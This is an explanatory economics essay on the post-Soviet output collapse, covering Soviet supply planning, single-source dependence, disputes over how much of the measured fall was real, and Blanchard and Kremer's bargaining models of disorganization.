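# Post-Soviet industrial collapse and the breakup of integrated supply networks

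## How the Soviet supply system worked and came apart

The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics, Russia by far the largest, and for most of its existence it ran as a single planned economy. State officials decided what each factory made, where it got its materials and who received its output. The federation dissolved in December 1991. In the years just before and after, factories lost suppliers, customers and the means of paying one another, and production fell steeply in every republic. *Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer 1997), a theoretical account of the collapse, reports that official output in ten of the fifteen countries was less than half its 1989 level in 1996. Economists still dispute how much of that fall was real and how much resulted from the broken links between firms. The answer depends on what those links were and how much each firm relied on them.

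### Planners, ministries and assigned suppliers

Four state bodies stood at the top of the system. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, set output targets. Goskomtsen set prices, Gosbank was the state bank, and Gossnab, the supply committee, matched the makers of materials and parts with the factories that used them. Below them were about fifty branch ministries, each responsible for one industry, such as agricultural machinery, electricity or the railways. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had some 46,000 industrial enterprises, about 25,000 of them in Russia, and the branch ministries ran roughly four-fifths of the total.

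A Soviet "enterprise" was usually a factory complex in or near one city, and it did much less than a Western company does. According to Joskow, Schmalensee and Tsukanova (1994), in *Competition Policy in Russia during and after Privatization*, its ministry performed many of the functions of a corporate head office. Ministry officials chose the enterprise's director, negotiated its targets, found its materials, guided its investment and research, and managed the distribution of its output. They also handled its dealings with enterprises under other ministries.

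Planners set a production total for each ministry, and the minister divided it among the ministry's enterprises. Gossnab then named each enterprise's trading partners, fixed the terms of delivery and arranged the transport. In principle, even one-centimeter and two-centimeter nails had separate targets, and Gossnab organized the delivery of 7,664 product groups. Its planners could not match so many suppliers and buyers from scratch, so they reused existing pairings, and factories stayed with old partners even after better-placed ones had opened.

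The planners also had a reason to stop factories from finding their own partners. Brown, Ickes and Ryterman (1993) point out in *The Myth of Monopoly* that control over distribution was one of the main ways of holding directors to the plan. Directors who could not choose their suppliers had little use for a list of alternatives, and no institution provided one. Many directors knew hardly anyone in the trade besides their assigned partners.

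Under Soviet planning, suppliers delivered mainly because the state could force them to produce and deliver, as Blanchard and Kremer stress. In a market economy, a supplier delivers because of a contract, the hope of further orders, or the buyer's ability to go elsewhere. Because the Soviet system relied on compulsion, it had few of the devices that hold supply relations together when no one can order deliveries.

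### Large plants and narrow product lines

Soviet officials believed that practically every industrial process became cheaper as its scale increased, no matter how large it already was. Fewer producers also meant less work for the planners. During the 1950s reformers cut the number of state enterprises from more than 200,000 to about 45,000, and the ministries had each remaining enterprise concentrate on a narrow range of goods.

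Russia's five truck complexes, for example, hardly overlapped in what they made. UAZ in Ulyanovsk made a light truck that carried less than one ton. GAZ in Nizhny Novgorod made trucks that carried roughly two and a half to four and a half tons, ZIL in Moscow made four- and five-ton models, and URALAZ in Miass made five-ton trucks with six-wheel drive. Anyone who needed an eleven-ton truck depended on KAMAZ in Naberezhnye Chelny.

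The plants were also large. In 1987, more than 7,000 Soviet industrial enterprises had over 1,000 workers each, and they produced about 75 percent of industrial output. The United States had about 1,700 manufacturing plants of that size, which accounted for just over 30 percent of value added, according to Joskow and colleagues.

The ministries worked against this specialization by trying to make their own inputs, whatever the cost, because deliveries from other ministries were unreliable. ZIL made its trucks from the raw castings onward. The energy ministry shipped Siberian timber thousands of kilometers west to its enterprises in the European part of the Soviet Union, while the timber ministry shipped its own timber east to Siberia. When the system failed, self-sufficiency protected plants that cast their own metal. But self-sufficiency within a ministry often meant separate enterprises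 coordinated by ministry officials, and some enterprises had workshops in more than one republic. Once the ministry was gone, a supplier that had been practically in-house could become an independent firm in a foreign country.

Supplies also traveled long distances. The Soviet economy moved about five times as much freight per unit of output as the American one. Railways carried some 90 percent of freight other than oil in pipelines, and shippers had to book months ahead without knowing the day of pickup or delivery. Trucks traveled only about 20 kilometers per haul on average, so a factory whose distant supplier failed could not simply send a driver to the next one.

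### Favors between managers

The plan never worked as written. Ministers set targets without knowing what their factories could produce, and directors had good reason to hide it. A director who revealed spare capacity got a higher target the next time, which economists call the ratchet effect. Gossnab, the state supply committee, also assigned many factories to suppliers that could not deliver on time. Directors had little legal remedy when this happened, and they lost money if they missed their targets.

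Most enterprises employed a *tolkach*, or "pusher", who obtained missing inputs through acquaintances, swaps and favors. The practice was formally illegal but very common. Linn (2004), in *Economic (Dis)Integration Matters*, judges these informal networks at least as important to daily operations as the links the planners had created.

The Soviet economy had two supply networks to lose. The official one depended on the ministries, and the unofficial one on personal ties between people who had something to trade, often over long distances. A good *tolkach*, or expediter, could find a carload of steel, but his work did not leave behind the knowledge that a market needs. Brown and colleagues note that because this work was illegal, it held back the growth of economy-wide information about supplies.

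### How much depended on a single source

Linn cites a 1993 tally by Snyder in which 34 of 65 items of agricultural equipment each had one producer for the entire Soviet Union. Joskow and colleagues reproduce a broader tabulation in which 87 percent of 5,885 machine-building products had a single maker, compared with 47 percent of chemical and wood products and 28 percent of metallurgical products. Some sole producers were in republics that would soon be foreign countries to Russia. All the Soviet Union's coal-mine hoists came from a plant in Donetsk, Ukraine, and all its sucker-rod pumps for oil wells came from Baku, Azerbaijan.

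Trade between the republics is a second measure. Gros (1995), in *The Disintegration of the Soviet Union*, took the following 1988 figures from the Soviet statistical yearbook.

| Republic | Population (millions) | Trade with other Soviet republics, percent of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.6 | 50 |
| Armenia | 3.5 | 48 |
| Latvia | 2.7 | 47 |
| Belarus | 10.1 | 45 |
| Kazakhstan | 16.5 | 29 |
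| Ukraine | 51.4 | 27 |
| Russia | 146.5 | 13 |

These numbers are rough because Gros had to assume that the relation between gross national product and the narrower Soviet measure of output was the same in every republic. Soviet prices make them less reliable still, because planners priced raw materials low and manufactured goods high. Gros estimated that this pricing gave the smaller industrial republics a hidden subsidy of 10 to 20 percent of their production.

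Size explains part of the gap between Estonia and Russia. Any country of 1.6 million people buys much of what it needs from outside, while a Russian factory's supplier was more likely to be in Russia. Gros finds that, given how closed the Soviet Union was to the rest of the world, trade among its republics had much the same structure as trade among market economies. But the level of trade was far higher than one would expect with open borders. Most of this trade was therefore likely to shrink in the long run whatever happened, though it was unclear how fast.

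The low Russian figure measures only dependence on other republics. A plant in the Urals could rely entirely on one supplier in Moscow without raising the figure.

### Was Russian industry a collection of monopolies?

In the early 1990s, most Russian and Western observers believed that monopolies dominated Russian industry. In a 1994 World Bank paper, Brown and colleagues used the 1989 Soviet census of industry to argue that this was a myth. Of 21,391 civilian enterprises in Russia, only 43 were the sole enterprise in their industry nationwide. Those 43 employed 0.2 percent of the civilian industrial workforce, and half of them had 285 workers or fewer.

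In their comparison of 331 matched manufacturing industries, the four largest enterprises in each industry accounted on average for 69 percent of employment in Russia and 36 percent in the United States. But many of the concentrated Russian industries were tiny. In the largest quarter of the industries, which employed almost 80 percent of the workers in the sample, both averages were about 40 percent. Russia did lack small firms. Joskow and colleagues, using separate data for 1991, found Russian industry somewhat more concentrated than American industry, but they also concluded that observers had overstated the monopoly problem.

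The two teams disagree about how large the enterprises were. Brown and colleagues compare the largest Russian enterprises with American companies and find the Russian ones smaller. Joskow and colleagues think an enterprise on one site is closer to a single American plant than to a company, and on that comparison the largest Soviet enterprises do look very large.

The finding that monopolies were rare and the finding that 87 percent of machine-building products had one maker can both be right, because they count different things. The census study sorted enterprises by industry, and "farm machinery and equipment" is one industry, with 147 enterprises in Russia alone. Snyder counted individual machines, and more than half of those had one producer. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether sellers could keep prices high once the state stopped setting them. The industry is the better unit for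 that question, because a plant that makes one kind of press can start making another if the price is high enough. But switching takes tools, drawings and time, so a factory that needs a particular part this month depends on whoever makes it now.

Brown and colleagues argued that the real barrier to competition was segmentation, the division of industry into chains of firms that had always dealt with one another. In the extreme case, each firm in a chain could be the only buyer from the one before it and the only seller to the next. In the autumn of 1992 they interviewed 75 firms across western Russia and found that directors were often unaware of alternative trading partners that the interviewers knew existed. They acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal, though they had heard nothing that contradicted it.

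So a firm could depend on one assigned supplier in an industry with dozens. Brown and colleagues blame ignorance, and expected some of the less efficient chains to break up as firms learned about their options. Blanchard and Kremer write of firms that "had or knew of only one supplier", which covers both ignorance and real scarcity. The difference matters because a director who doesn't know of other suppliers can ask around, but if no other plant makes the part, somebody has to build or convert one.

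### Specificity and fixed proportions

A hay-baler factory in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, illustrates this dependence. According to Linn, who cites a study by Hare and colleagues, the factory supplied balers to the whole Soviet Union but needed a compressor part that only two plants made, one in Estonia and one in Russia.

The first term is *specificity*. A relation between two firms is specific if they gain more from dealing with each other than from taking their next best alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that one part is worth 100 rubles to the baler factory, which has nowhere else to get it, and that the Estonian plant could earn 20 rubles by putting the same metal and labor to another use. The deal gives the two firms a joint gain of 80 rubles, which they lose if it falls through. If dozens of firms made the part and dozens bought it, either side could walk away and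 lose little, and the relation would not be specific. Specificity does not determine how the partners divide the 80 rubles. Under planning they did not have to settle this, because officials set the price and ordered the delivery. Once the officials are gone, firms that need each other may fail to agree on terms, and output is lost. Blanchard and Kremer call this *disorganization*.

The second term is *fixed-proportions* production, also called Leontief production after the economist Wassily Leontief. It means that a product needs every input in a set ratio, so that the scarcest input limits output:

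output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Here each x is the amount of an input on hand, and each a is the amount needed to make one unit of the product. If each baler needs one compressor part and the factory has 500 of them, it can finish only 500 balers, even with 1,000 sets of everything else. The other 500 sets sit unused until more compressor parts arrive. After independence, the Estonian deliveries stopped because the factory could not pay in hard currency, and its production immediately fell by about half. The formula gives the same drop if the Estonian plant had been supplying roughly half the compressor parts.

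Real factories are more flexible than the formula implies. They hold stocks, repair old parts, alter designs and make things in their own workshops, and Soviet factories had more practice at this than most. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another *substitutability*. It is usually low over a week and higher over several years, which is one reason the speed of the breakup mattered so much.

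### From enterprise reform to separate currencies, 1987–1993

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, first tried to strengthen planning. The government created superministries to supervise the existing ministries and encouraged mergers. It changed course in 1987. Reforms over the next two years transferred the power to appoint directors from the ministries to workers' collectives and gave most managers more control over investment. State orders gradually replaced the old plan. Under a state order, the government contracted for a percentage of a factory's output and guaranteed the inputs for that portion. The factory had to find its own inputs for any additional output, which it could sell or barter, still at controlled prices.

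The center formally controlled most industrial output through state orders until the end of 1990, but its power to enforce them was already fading. Blanchard and Kremer mention some evidence that firms felt less bound by the plan from the mid-1980s, as reform came to look more likely. Harrison (2002) models the Soviet system as a game between a dictator and a producer, and argues that coercion can sustain high output as long as the dictator's threats are credible. He finds the facts consistent with a collapse triggered by the strike movement of 1989. That year is a plausible turning point, though consistency with a model is a fairly weak test.

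In the "war of laws" that followed, one republic after another declared that its laws took precedence over the Union's, while the Union government insisted on the opposite. Politicians at the highest level discussed four major reform programs in 1990 alone, but none took effect. The republics' governments also gained increasing control over the taxes that enterprises paid, while the Union still had to pay its subsidies, so its deficit widened. *The Nature of the Depression in the Former Soviet Union* (1993) reports that from early 1991, republics threatened to withhold deliveries from one another as a political weapon.

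The ministries were breaking up at the same time. In 1990 and 1991 directors had to find their own suppliers and customers, most of them for the first time, and they had not been chosen for their skill at it. Managers often told Joskow and colleagues how hard those two years had been. Many firms got by on barter.

In 1991 the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (CMEA), the trade bloc of the Soviet Union and its allies, disbanded, and its Central European members turned to Western markets. In May the republics and the Union government agreed on a new treaty to divide powers between them. An attempted coup in August kept the treaty from taking effect, and within four months the Soviet Union dissolved. Most of the republics outside the Baltics joined a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS). By then Russian output had fallen about 9 percent in a year, and prices had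 more than doubled.

All of that happened before the Russian government freed most prices in January 1992, a reform that many Russians later blamed for the crisis. By that year, almost no branch ministries were left. Their officials had mostly regrouped into trade associations, often under the same managers. Nine-tenths of the old construction-materials ministry's enterprises, for example, joined the Construction Materials Association. The associations still helped their members find inputs, but members were free to decline the help.

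After the Soviet Union dissolved, several of the new countries kept the ruble through 1992 and much of 1993. This arrangement, known as the ruble zone, broke up in late 1993. By the start of 1994, according to Gros, the fifteen states had fifteen currencies and customs barriers along what had been internal borders.

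## How far output fell and how much of the fall was real

After 1989, official gross domestic product (GDP) fell by very different amounts across the former Soviet bloc. The smallest decline was 13 percent, which the Czech Republic reached in 1992, and the largest was 77 percent, which Georgia reached in 1994. Åslund (2001), in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism*, gives both figures and argues that bad statistics created most of the apparent collapse. The official figures do exaggerate the collapse, but his corrections understate it.

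### The official record

The table shows how far official GDP fell in each republic from 1989 to its lowest year. For republics that reached their low after 1995, the figure combines the 1995 level in Åslund's tables with the later annual growth rates.

| Republic | Lowest year | Official fall in GDP since 1989, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 1995 | 20 |
| Estonia | 1994 | 34 |
| Belarus | 1995 | 37 |
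| Kazakhstan | 1995 | 39 |
| Lithuania | 1994 | 44 |
| Russia | 1998 | 44 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1995 | 47 |
| Turkmenistan | 1997 | 47 |
| Latvia | 1995 | 49 |
| Armenia | 1993 | 56 to 69 |
| Ukraine | 1999 | 61 |
| Azerbaijan | 1995 | 63 |
| Tajikistan | 1996 | 66 |
| Moldova | 1999 | 69 |
| Georgia | 1994 | 77 |

Armenia's figure is a range because the two international bodies that supplied Åslund's data disagree. Four of the six worst cases (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Tajikistan) went through wars, and Moldova had a smaller conflict, so their losses are a poor guide to what the economic breakup did by itself. Ukraine had no war in those years and still lost 61 percent of its output. The former Soviet republics lost nearly twice as much on average as Eastern Europe, according to Dolinskaya (2002), an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Russia produced as much as three-quarters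 of the republics' combined output, so any estimate for the whole region depends mostly on Russia.

Statisticians later revised many of these output figures, usually upward. In 1999 the Lithuanian authorities revised the recorded loss for 1989 to 1993 from 63 percent to 40 percent. Blanchard and Kremer, using data published in 1996, counted ten republics whose output that year was below half its 1989 level. In the figures available to Åslund a few years later, five republics were below half: Ukraine, Moldova, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Tajikistan.

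Industry shrank faster than the rest of the economy. The Moscow Times' *Georgia Heads Industry Decline* reported that industrial output in the CIS was 27.6 percent lower in the first half of 1994 than a year earlier. The drop was 50 percent in Georgia, 36 percent in Ukraine, 31.5 percent in Belarus and 29 percent in Kazakhstan. In Russia, industry and construction fell from 48 percent of GDP in 1991 to 39 percent in 1995, while GDP fell by about a third. These figures imply that Russian industrial output fell by nearly half in four years, though changes in relative prices make this a rough estimate.

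### Which Russian industries shrank most

By 1996, the output of light industry, which makes textiles, clothing and shoes, was 84 percent below its 1991 level. Civilian machine-building had fallen by 57 percent and food processing by 44 percent.

Producers of fuel and metals could sell their output abroad, while most textile mills and machine builders could not. Across the former bloc, exports of raw materials and semi-finished goods grew while manufacturing shrank. Russian oil production still fell. Linn notes that in 1998 it was at its lowest in decades, but the decline had lasted fifteen years, so it began well before the Soviet Union broke up.

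The contrast between branches fits two explanations. Åslund argues that Soviet goods got worse with each stage of processing, from excellent raw materials to shoddy metals and chemicals to consumer goods hardly worth buying. On this view, the branches that shrank most made the products people wanted least. But machines and finished goods need more inputs from more suppliers than crude oil does, so broken supply links would have hit the same branches hardest.

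### Padded reports and the choice of starting year

Soviet ministers, managers and workers earned bonuses for gross output, so all of them had a reason to exaggerate it. Åslund puts the exaggeration at about 5 percent of GDP. After the planned economy ended, the incentive reversed, because firms that reported less paid less tax. If a hypothetical factory made 100 units every year but reported 105 before the change and 90 after it, statisticians would record a 14 percent fall even though production had stayed the same.

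Åslund leaves the padding out of his final calculation, but he does move the starting year from 1989 to 1991 because he wants to measure what happened after communism. This excludes losses equal to about 5 percent of 1989 GDP in the average republic. The later start suits his purpose, but 1989 is a better starting year for measuring the output lost to the breakup, because the ministries that had coordinated supplies were already breaking up in 1990 and 1991.

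Åslund also leaves out military spending. He estimates that the Soviet government spent about a quarter of GDP on the military, while the Russian government soon spent about 3 percent. When a factory stops making tanks, output really falls, even if no household is worse off. His case for a smaller fall is therefore stronger for living standards than for output.

### Unrecorded activity and the electricity check

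The largest correction is for private activity that firms hid or statisticians failed to count. Nobody can measure this activity directly, so economists usually estimate it from electricity use, because hidden and reported businesses both use electricity. In most countries, electricity use and total output rise and fall at about the same rate.

Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, use electricity consumption to estimate Ukraine's total output, including unofficial activity. They set total output in 1989 at 100 and assume, from earlier research on the Soviet second economy, that 12 of this was unofficial, which leaves 88 for the official economy. By 1994 electricity use had fallen by 25 percent, so they put total output at about 75. Official GDP had fallen to about 39 on the same scale. The difference of 36 is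 their estimate of unofficial activity, nearly half of total output.

The assumed 12 affects how much of the 75 counts as unofficial, but the 75 itself depends only on electricity use and its *elasticity*, the percentage change in electricity use that goes with a 1 percent change in output. Kaufmann and Kaliberda start with an elasticity of 1. In a more cautious version, they assume that electricity use fell more slowly than output in most of the former Soviet Union, so that a 10 percent drop in electricity use means an 11.5 percent drop in output. Ukraine's total loss is then 28 percent instead of 25.

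Blanchard and Kremer cite an estimate by Kaufmann and Kaliberda that output in the former Soviet countries fell by 35 percent from 1989 to 1994. Johnson, Kaufmann and Shleifer (1997) extended the calculation to 1995 in *The Unofficial Economy in Transition*, and Åslund takes his correction from them. It reduces the average fall for eight CIS countries from 54 percent to 36 percent. The 35 and 36 percent estimates don't independently confirm each other, because they use the same method and Kaufmann worked on both. The 36 percent figure is a simple average that gives Georgia the same weight as Russia, where the estimated fall is 26 percent.

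Estimates of output based on electricity use can be too low or too high. They are too low if firms use power more efficiently, shift from smelting to services, or steal electricity. But a half-idle factory still needs light, and households may switch from gas to electric heating, so electricity use can hold up while output falls. The difference is then wrongly counted as hidden activity. Kaufmann and Kaliberda think the errors roughly cancel and, if anything, make their estimates of the hidden economy too low.

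There are good reasons to doubt that electricity use tracked output in the former Soviet Union. In 1994 industry paid 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Russia and 1.4 cents in Ukraine, compared with 5.2 in Hungary, and many customers did not pay their bills, so few managers had much reason to save power. Åslund himself writes that energy use per unit of output at first rose everywhere, which would make electricity overstate output. Idle plants that still draw power distort the figures most where production fell most, which is also where the method finds the most hidden activity. Hanousek and Palda (2004) argue more generally in *Mission Implausible III* that the relation between electricity and output changes too quickly in such economies to infer one from the other. Johnson and colleagues did leave out two countries where the relation had clearly failed, Armenia, where power generation had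 broken down, and Kyrgyzstan, where people were switching to electricity from other fuels.

Surveys offer some independent evidence of the hidden economy's size. In Ukrainian surveys from 1993 to 1995, non-state firms reported that roughly half their activity was unofficial. In the summer of 1994, about 70 percent of a sample of current and former state employees in Ukrainian cities had unofficial work, and the sample as a whole earned more than half its income that way. These samples were small or partial, but they make it hard to believe the hidden economy was trivial. Kaufmann and Kaliberda say their own figures should be treated as orders of magnitude, which seems right.

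Åslund also counts some unofficial output twice when he uses these estimates. Johnson and colleagues calculated their unofficial shares when official data put Russian GDP in 1995 at 49 percent of its 1989 level. By the time Åslund wrote, the official figure was 60 percent. He applied the old shares to the new figures, although, as he says, the revisions had gradually added activity that statisticians used to miss. For Ukraine, the electricity estimates imply that total output in 1995 was about 68 percent of its 1991 level, but his table shows 76 percent.

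### Goods nobody wanted

Some Soviet factories made their materials less valuable by processing them. Åslund gives the example of canneries that turned excellent fresh fish into preserves that were often inedible. If the fresh fish would have sold for 10 rubles and the can was worth 2, the cannery destroyed 8 rubles of value, but the national accounts recorded its work as an addition to GDP. When such a cannery closes, official output falls but the country is better off. Åslund calls this *value detraction* and thinks it plausibly came to about 20 percent of GDP in most communist countries.

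Åslund's argument that some Soviet output was worthless is sound, but the way he measured that output is a problem. He had no direct data on it, so he used the decline in industry's share of GDP. In Russia that share fell by 9 percentage points between 1991 and 1995, and he removed 9 percent from the 1991 starting level.

Åslund's correction treats a fall in industry's share of GDP as the end of wasteful production, but that share falls whenever industry shrinks faster than the rest of the economy, whatever the reason. A hay-baler factory in Bishkek lost half its production because it could not get compressor parts, and the correction would count the missing balers as waste. Georgia is an even clearer case, because shelling and blackouts stop useful production as well as waste. Industry's share of Georgian GDP fell by 18 percentage points during years of civil war, and the correction raises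 the country's 1995 output from 61 to 77 percent of the 1991 level.

### Hidden trade subsidies

Åslund's last correction is for the hidden subsidy that Soviet pricing gave the smaller industrial republics. He uses estimates by the economist Tarr, who valued it at 16 percent of GDP in Moldova, 13 percent in Estonia and 11 percent in Latvia in 1990. Russia, which sold its oil and gas cheaply, gave up the equivalent of 18 percent of its own GDP. Åslund subtracts the subsidies from the recipients' starting GDP, arguing that they were lost because of independence rather than the move to markets.

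Subtracting lost Russian fuel subsidies from the measured fall in output confuses income with output. Official growth rates use constant prices, so they are meant to track quantities. If Moldova's fuel bill rises but its factories produce as much as before, Moldovans are poorer, yet real GDP need not change. If the higher bill forces the factories to cut production, output has fallen, and subtracting the subsidy understates the fall. The correction does not change the estimate for Russia, which paid the subsidies.

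The next table compares the results. The official figures are the ones Johnson and colleagues used in 1997, before the later revisions.

| Country | Official fall in GDP, 1989–95, percent | Fall including unofficial activity, 1989–95 (Johnson and colleagues) | Åslund's final estimate, 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 51 | 26 | 6 |
| Ukraine | 61 | 33 | 15 |
| Kazakhstan | 54 | 38 | 3 |
| Belarus | 44 | 39 | 22 |
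| Uzbekistan | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Moldova | 57 | 41 | 35 |
| Azerbaijan | 69 | 30 | no estimate |
| Georgia | 84 | 62 | 22 |

Åslund describes the Russian result as no contraction at all. About half of the reduction from 51 percent to 6 percent comes from the electricity estimates, and the rest from the later starting year, the double counting and the deduction for unwanted goods.

### Trade, poverty and freight

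Linn takes Åslund's doubts about the data seriously but thinks he neglects the collapse of trade within the region and the rise in poverty. Trade among the CIS countries fell by more than four-fifths between 1991 and 1993. Åslund replies that much of this trade was in goods nobody wanted, and that poverty rose because incomes became less equal. Neither fact establishes how much of the fall in output was real, though the loss of so much trade probably reduced useful production too. Linn concedes that it may be impossible to separate worthless activities from inefficient ones that still produced something of value.

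Physical quantities are a better measure of the fall because they do not depend on Soviet prices. Russian freight traffic fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1997, slightly more than official GDP. Uncounted trucks may have carried some of the missing goods, and Soviet planners had always shipped too much too far. Even so, Russian firms are unlikely to have made nearly as many goods as before while moving so many fewer. In Kyrgyzstan, which lost most of its Soviet export markets, the sheep population fell from about 13 million in 1990 to 3 million in 2002.

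Åslund also points to falling infant mortality in most of the region and to the lack of social unrest. But Russian men's life expectancy dropped from 64.4 years in 1989 to 57.3 in 1994, which he attributes mainly to psychological shock and less to cheaper vodka. Health and votes are weak evidence about production. *The Great Contractions in Russia, the Baltics and the Other Countries*, an IMF working paper from 2000, assessed the reliability of the official statistics and still treated the falls in output as real contractions that needed explaining.

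### A range for the real fall

For Russia between 1989 and 1995, the electricity-based estimate of 26 percent is a reasonable lower limit for the fall in output, because its most likely sources of error, idle plants and cheap power, make the fall look too small. The revised official figure of 40 percent is a reasonable upper limit, since statisticians were probably still missing some private business. Accepting Åslund's full deduction for unwanted goods would reduce the lower limit to about 19 percent. Linn puts the losses of the Western industrial countries in the Great Depression at 20 to 30 percent.

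The lower and upper limits for the real fall are a few points higher for the former Soviet Union as a whole than for Russia, because most of the other republics did worse. A real fall of roughly 30 to 40 percent is defensible, and Kaufmann and Kaliberda's estimate of 35 percent is in the middle of that range. The fall varied far more between individual countries, from about a fifth in Uzbekistan to well over half in Georgia. In Russia, between half and four-fifths of the fall that statisticians first reported was a real loss of production.

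## Why production chains broke when firms had to bargain

Few economists expected output to fall by 30 to 40 percent. Soviet controls had caused so much waste that removing them should have let the same factories produce more. In *Transition Economics. Transition and Economics*, written about 25 years after the reforms began, Roland recalls that economists expected fighting inflation to cause some contraction, but did not expect freeing prices to reduce output. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist and leading authority on planned economies, later wrote that he "did not predict the deep recession that followed" (quoted in Campos and Coricelli's 2002 research survey, *Growth in Transition*).

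Blanchard and Kremer argue that much of the loss came from failed bargains involving state firms, meaning firms that had existed under planning, even if they were later privatized. They built three small models in which firms fail to agree on a deal that would make all of them better off. In each model, production depends on every participant, but the deal fails for a different reason.

### Producing first and bargaining afterwards

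Suppose a metals plant has a batch of alloy that five factories must work on in turn before a distributor can sell the finished gearbox for 1 ruble. A half-finished gearbox is worth nothing outside the chain. Each factory knows only the supplier and buyer that the planners assigned to it, and it must buy its input and do its work before it can settle a price with the next firm.

Once a factory has paid for its input and done its work, it has nowhere else to sell, so the next firm can insist on a lower price. Economists call this *hold-up*. Blanchard and Kremer assume that the two firms split the gains from the deal equally.

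The prices are easiest to work out from the end of the chain. Factory 5 and the distributor split 1 ruble equally, so factory 5 gets 0.50. When factory 4 sells to factory 5, both know that the gearbox will bring factory 5 only 0.50, so factory 4 gets half of that, or 0.25.

| Seller | What the buyer expects to receive | Price the seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Factory 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Factory 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
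| Factory 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Factory 2 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Factory 1 | 0.063 | 0.031 |

With n factories, factory 1 gets (1/2)ⁿ rubles, so it cannot pay the metals plant more than that for the alloy. With five factories, the limit is about 0.03 rubles. If a private workshop offers 0.04, the metals plant sells to the workshop and all five factories stop. The economy loses a product worth 1 ruble and gets one worth 0.04, a loss of 96 percent. If the chain kept running and the metals plant got 0.10 and the other six firms got 0.15 each, all seven would be better off. They cannot reach that division because nobody can make a binding promise before the work is done.

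Longer chains are far more fragile. With two factories, the workshop would have to offer more than 0.25 to divert the alloy, but with ten, an offer of 0.001 would be enough. Blanchard and Kremer suggest that the steps in the chain could also stand for republics that a good has to cross on its way to the buyer.

The exact numbers depend on the equal split. If each seller could keep 80 percent of what its buyer expects to receive, factory 1 would get 0.33 and have no reason to take the offer of 0.04. The result also depends on half-finished goods being worth less outside the chain than the raw material. Blanchard and Kremer note that if the goods' outside value never fell below that of the raw material and rose with each step of processing, the chain would run whenever it was efficient. The assumption of low outside value fits a part made to one customer's drawings much better than it fits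 sheet steel or plain cloth, which many firms can use.

The inability to sign contracts in advance is just as important. The chain would run if contracts were enforceable and the alloy was worth less than 1 ruble elsewhere, or if the state could still force the metals plant to deliver. Blanchard and Kremer therefore trace the collapse to better private opportunities combined with weaker compulsion. Both changes were under way before 1991, which may help explain why the Soviet economy was already deteriorating.

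### One price for suppliers with hidden alternatives

Bargaining can also fail without hold-up, even when firms exchange goods for cash on the spot. Suppose a state firm needs four inputs, each from a different supplier. It makes 4 units of output with all four inputs and nothing if any one is missing. Each supplier could use its input in some other way, perhaps by selling it abroad. Each supplier knows what its own alternative is worth, but the firm knows only that the values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

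The firm cannot tell whether a supplier that asks for more money has a better offer or is bluffing. Blanchard and Kremer assume that the firm names one price, which each supplier can take or leave. If any supplier refuses, the firm shuts down and all four suppliers turn to their alternatives.

Let the maximum be 1. No alternative is then worth more than the input contributes to the firm's output, so the efficient outcome is for all four suppliers to deliver every time. The firm could make sure of this by paying 1 for each input, but it would have no profit left. At a lower price p, each supplier accepts with probability p, and all four accept with probability p⁴. This gives

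expected profit = p⁴ × 4(1 − p)

The firm's most profitable price is 0.80 for four suppliers, or n/(n+1) for n suppliers. Each supplier accepts it 80 percent of the time, but all four accept only 41 percent of the time. Average output, including what the suppliers produce elsewhere when the firm shuts down, is 0.75 of the efficient level. A price of 0.90 would raise the chance of production to 66 percent but reduce the firm's expected profit from 0.33 to 0.26.

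As long as a supplier's best possible alternative is worth less than 0.80, the firm matches its value and every supplier delivers. Above 0.80, the firm stops raising its price and total output begins to fall. Output does not return to its old level until the best possible alternative is worth about 2. The damage therefore comes from mediocre opportunities, which draw suppliers away without making up for the firm's lost output.

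The number of suppliers matters less here than in a chain. When the maximum outside offer is 1, average output is 0.88 of the efficient level with one supplier, 0.80 with two and 0.71 with ten. The worst case is a very large number of suppliers, where output halves as soon as the maximum passes 1 because at least one supplier almost certainly has a better offer.

Paying each supplier according to the alternative it reports, instead of offering a single take-it-or-leave-it price, also fails when there are many suppliers, according to theoretical work that Blanchard and Kremer cite. One report among many hardly affects whether the firm operates, so a supplier risks little by exaggerating what it could get elsewhere, and the firm cannot let its payments depend much on the reports.

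Blanchard and Kremer also reverse the roles, so that the suppliers name the prices and only the firm knows what its product will sell for, which could be anything from 0 to 4. Each of the four suppliers asks for 0.80, so the firm would have to pay 3.20 in all, and it produces only a fifth of the time. The suppliers have no outside opportunities in this version, so their freedom to set prices is enough to stop production. Officials who each sell a separate permit to the same business can have a similar effect.

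Both versions require that one side has private information and the other has some power over the price. If the firm knew what each supplier could earn elsewhere, it could pay each one just enough to deliver. Blanchard and Kremer acknowledge that the model overstates the harm from private business because it leaves out the new suppliers that a growing private sector creates. They expect the harm to dominate early and the benefit later, since new suppliers take time to appear.

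### Leaving because others might leave

In the pricing model, suppliers that refuse an offer lose nothing by waiting to see whether the firm will produce. Key workers often have to choose sooner. An engineer or manager with an offer from a foreign company may have to accept it before knowing whether colleagues will stay. Suppliers face the same problem if the firm can pay them only after it has sold its product.

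Suppose a firm depends on five key workers. If all five stay, each produces 1 and earns 1. If even one leaves, the firm has to hire a less capable replacement, and output and pay drop to 0.20 per worker. Each worker knows their own outside offer but not the others'.

If outside offers range from 0 to 0.70, all five workers do best if they all stay. A worker who expects the other four to stay will stay too, since no offer matches the wage of 1. But a worker who expects someone to leave can count on little more than 0.20, and will accept almost any offer above that. If all five expect someone to leave, at least one almost certainly will. Either expectation comes true if everyone holds it, so the model has two *equilibria*, or outcomes in which no one gains by changing only their own choice. A firm can therefore fail only because its workers or suppliers expect it to.

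The workers could talk it over. They all prefer that everyone stays, so none has a reason to mislead the others. But an agreement to stay is fragile. If each worker sees a small chance that a colleague will leave for no good reason, staying becomes less attractive to all of them, and the danger grows with the size of the group.

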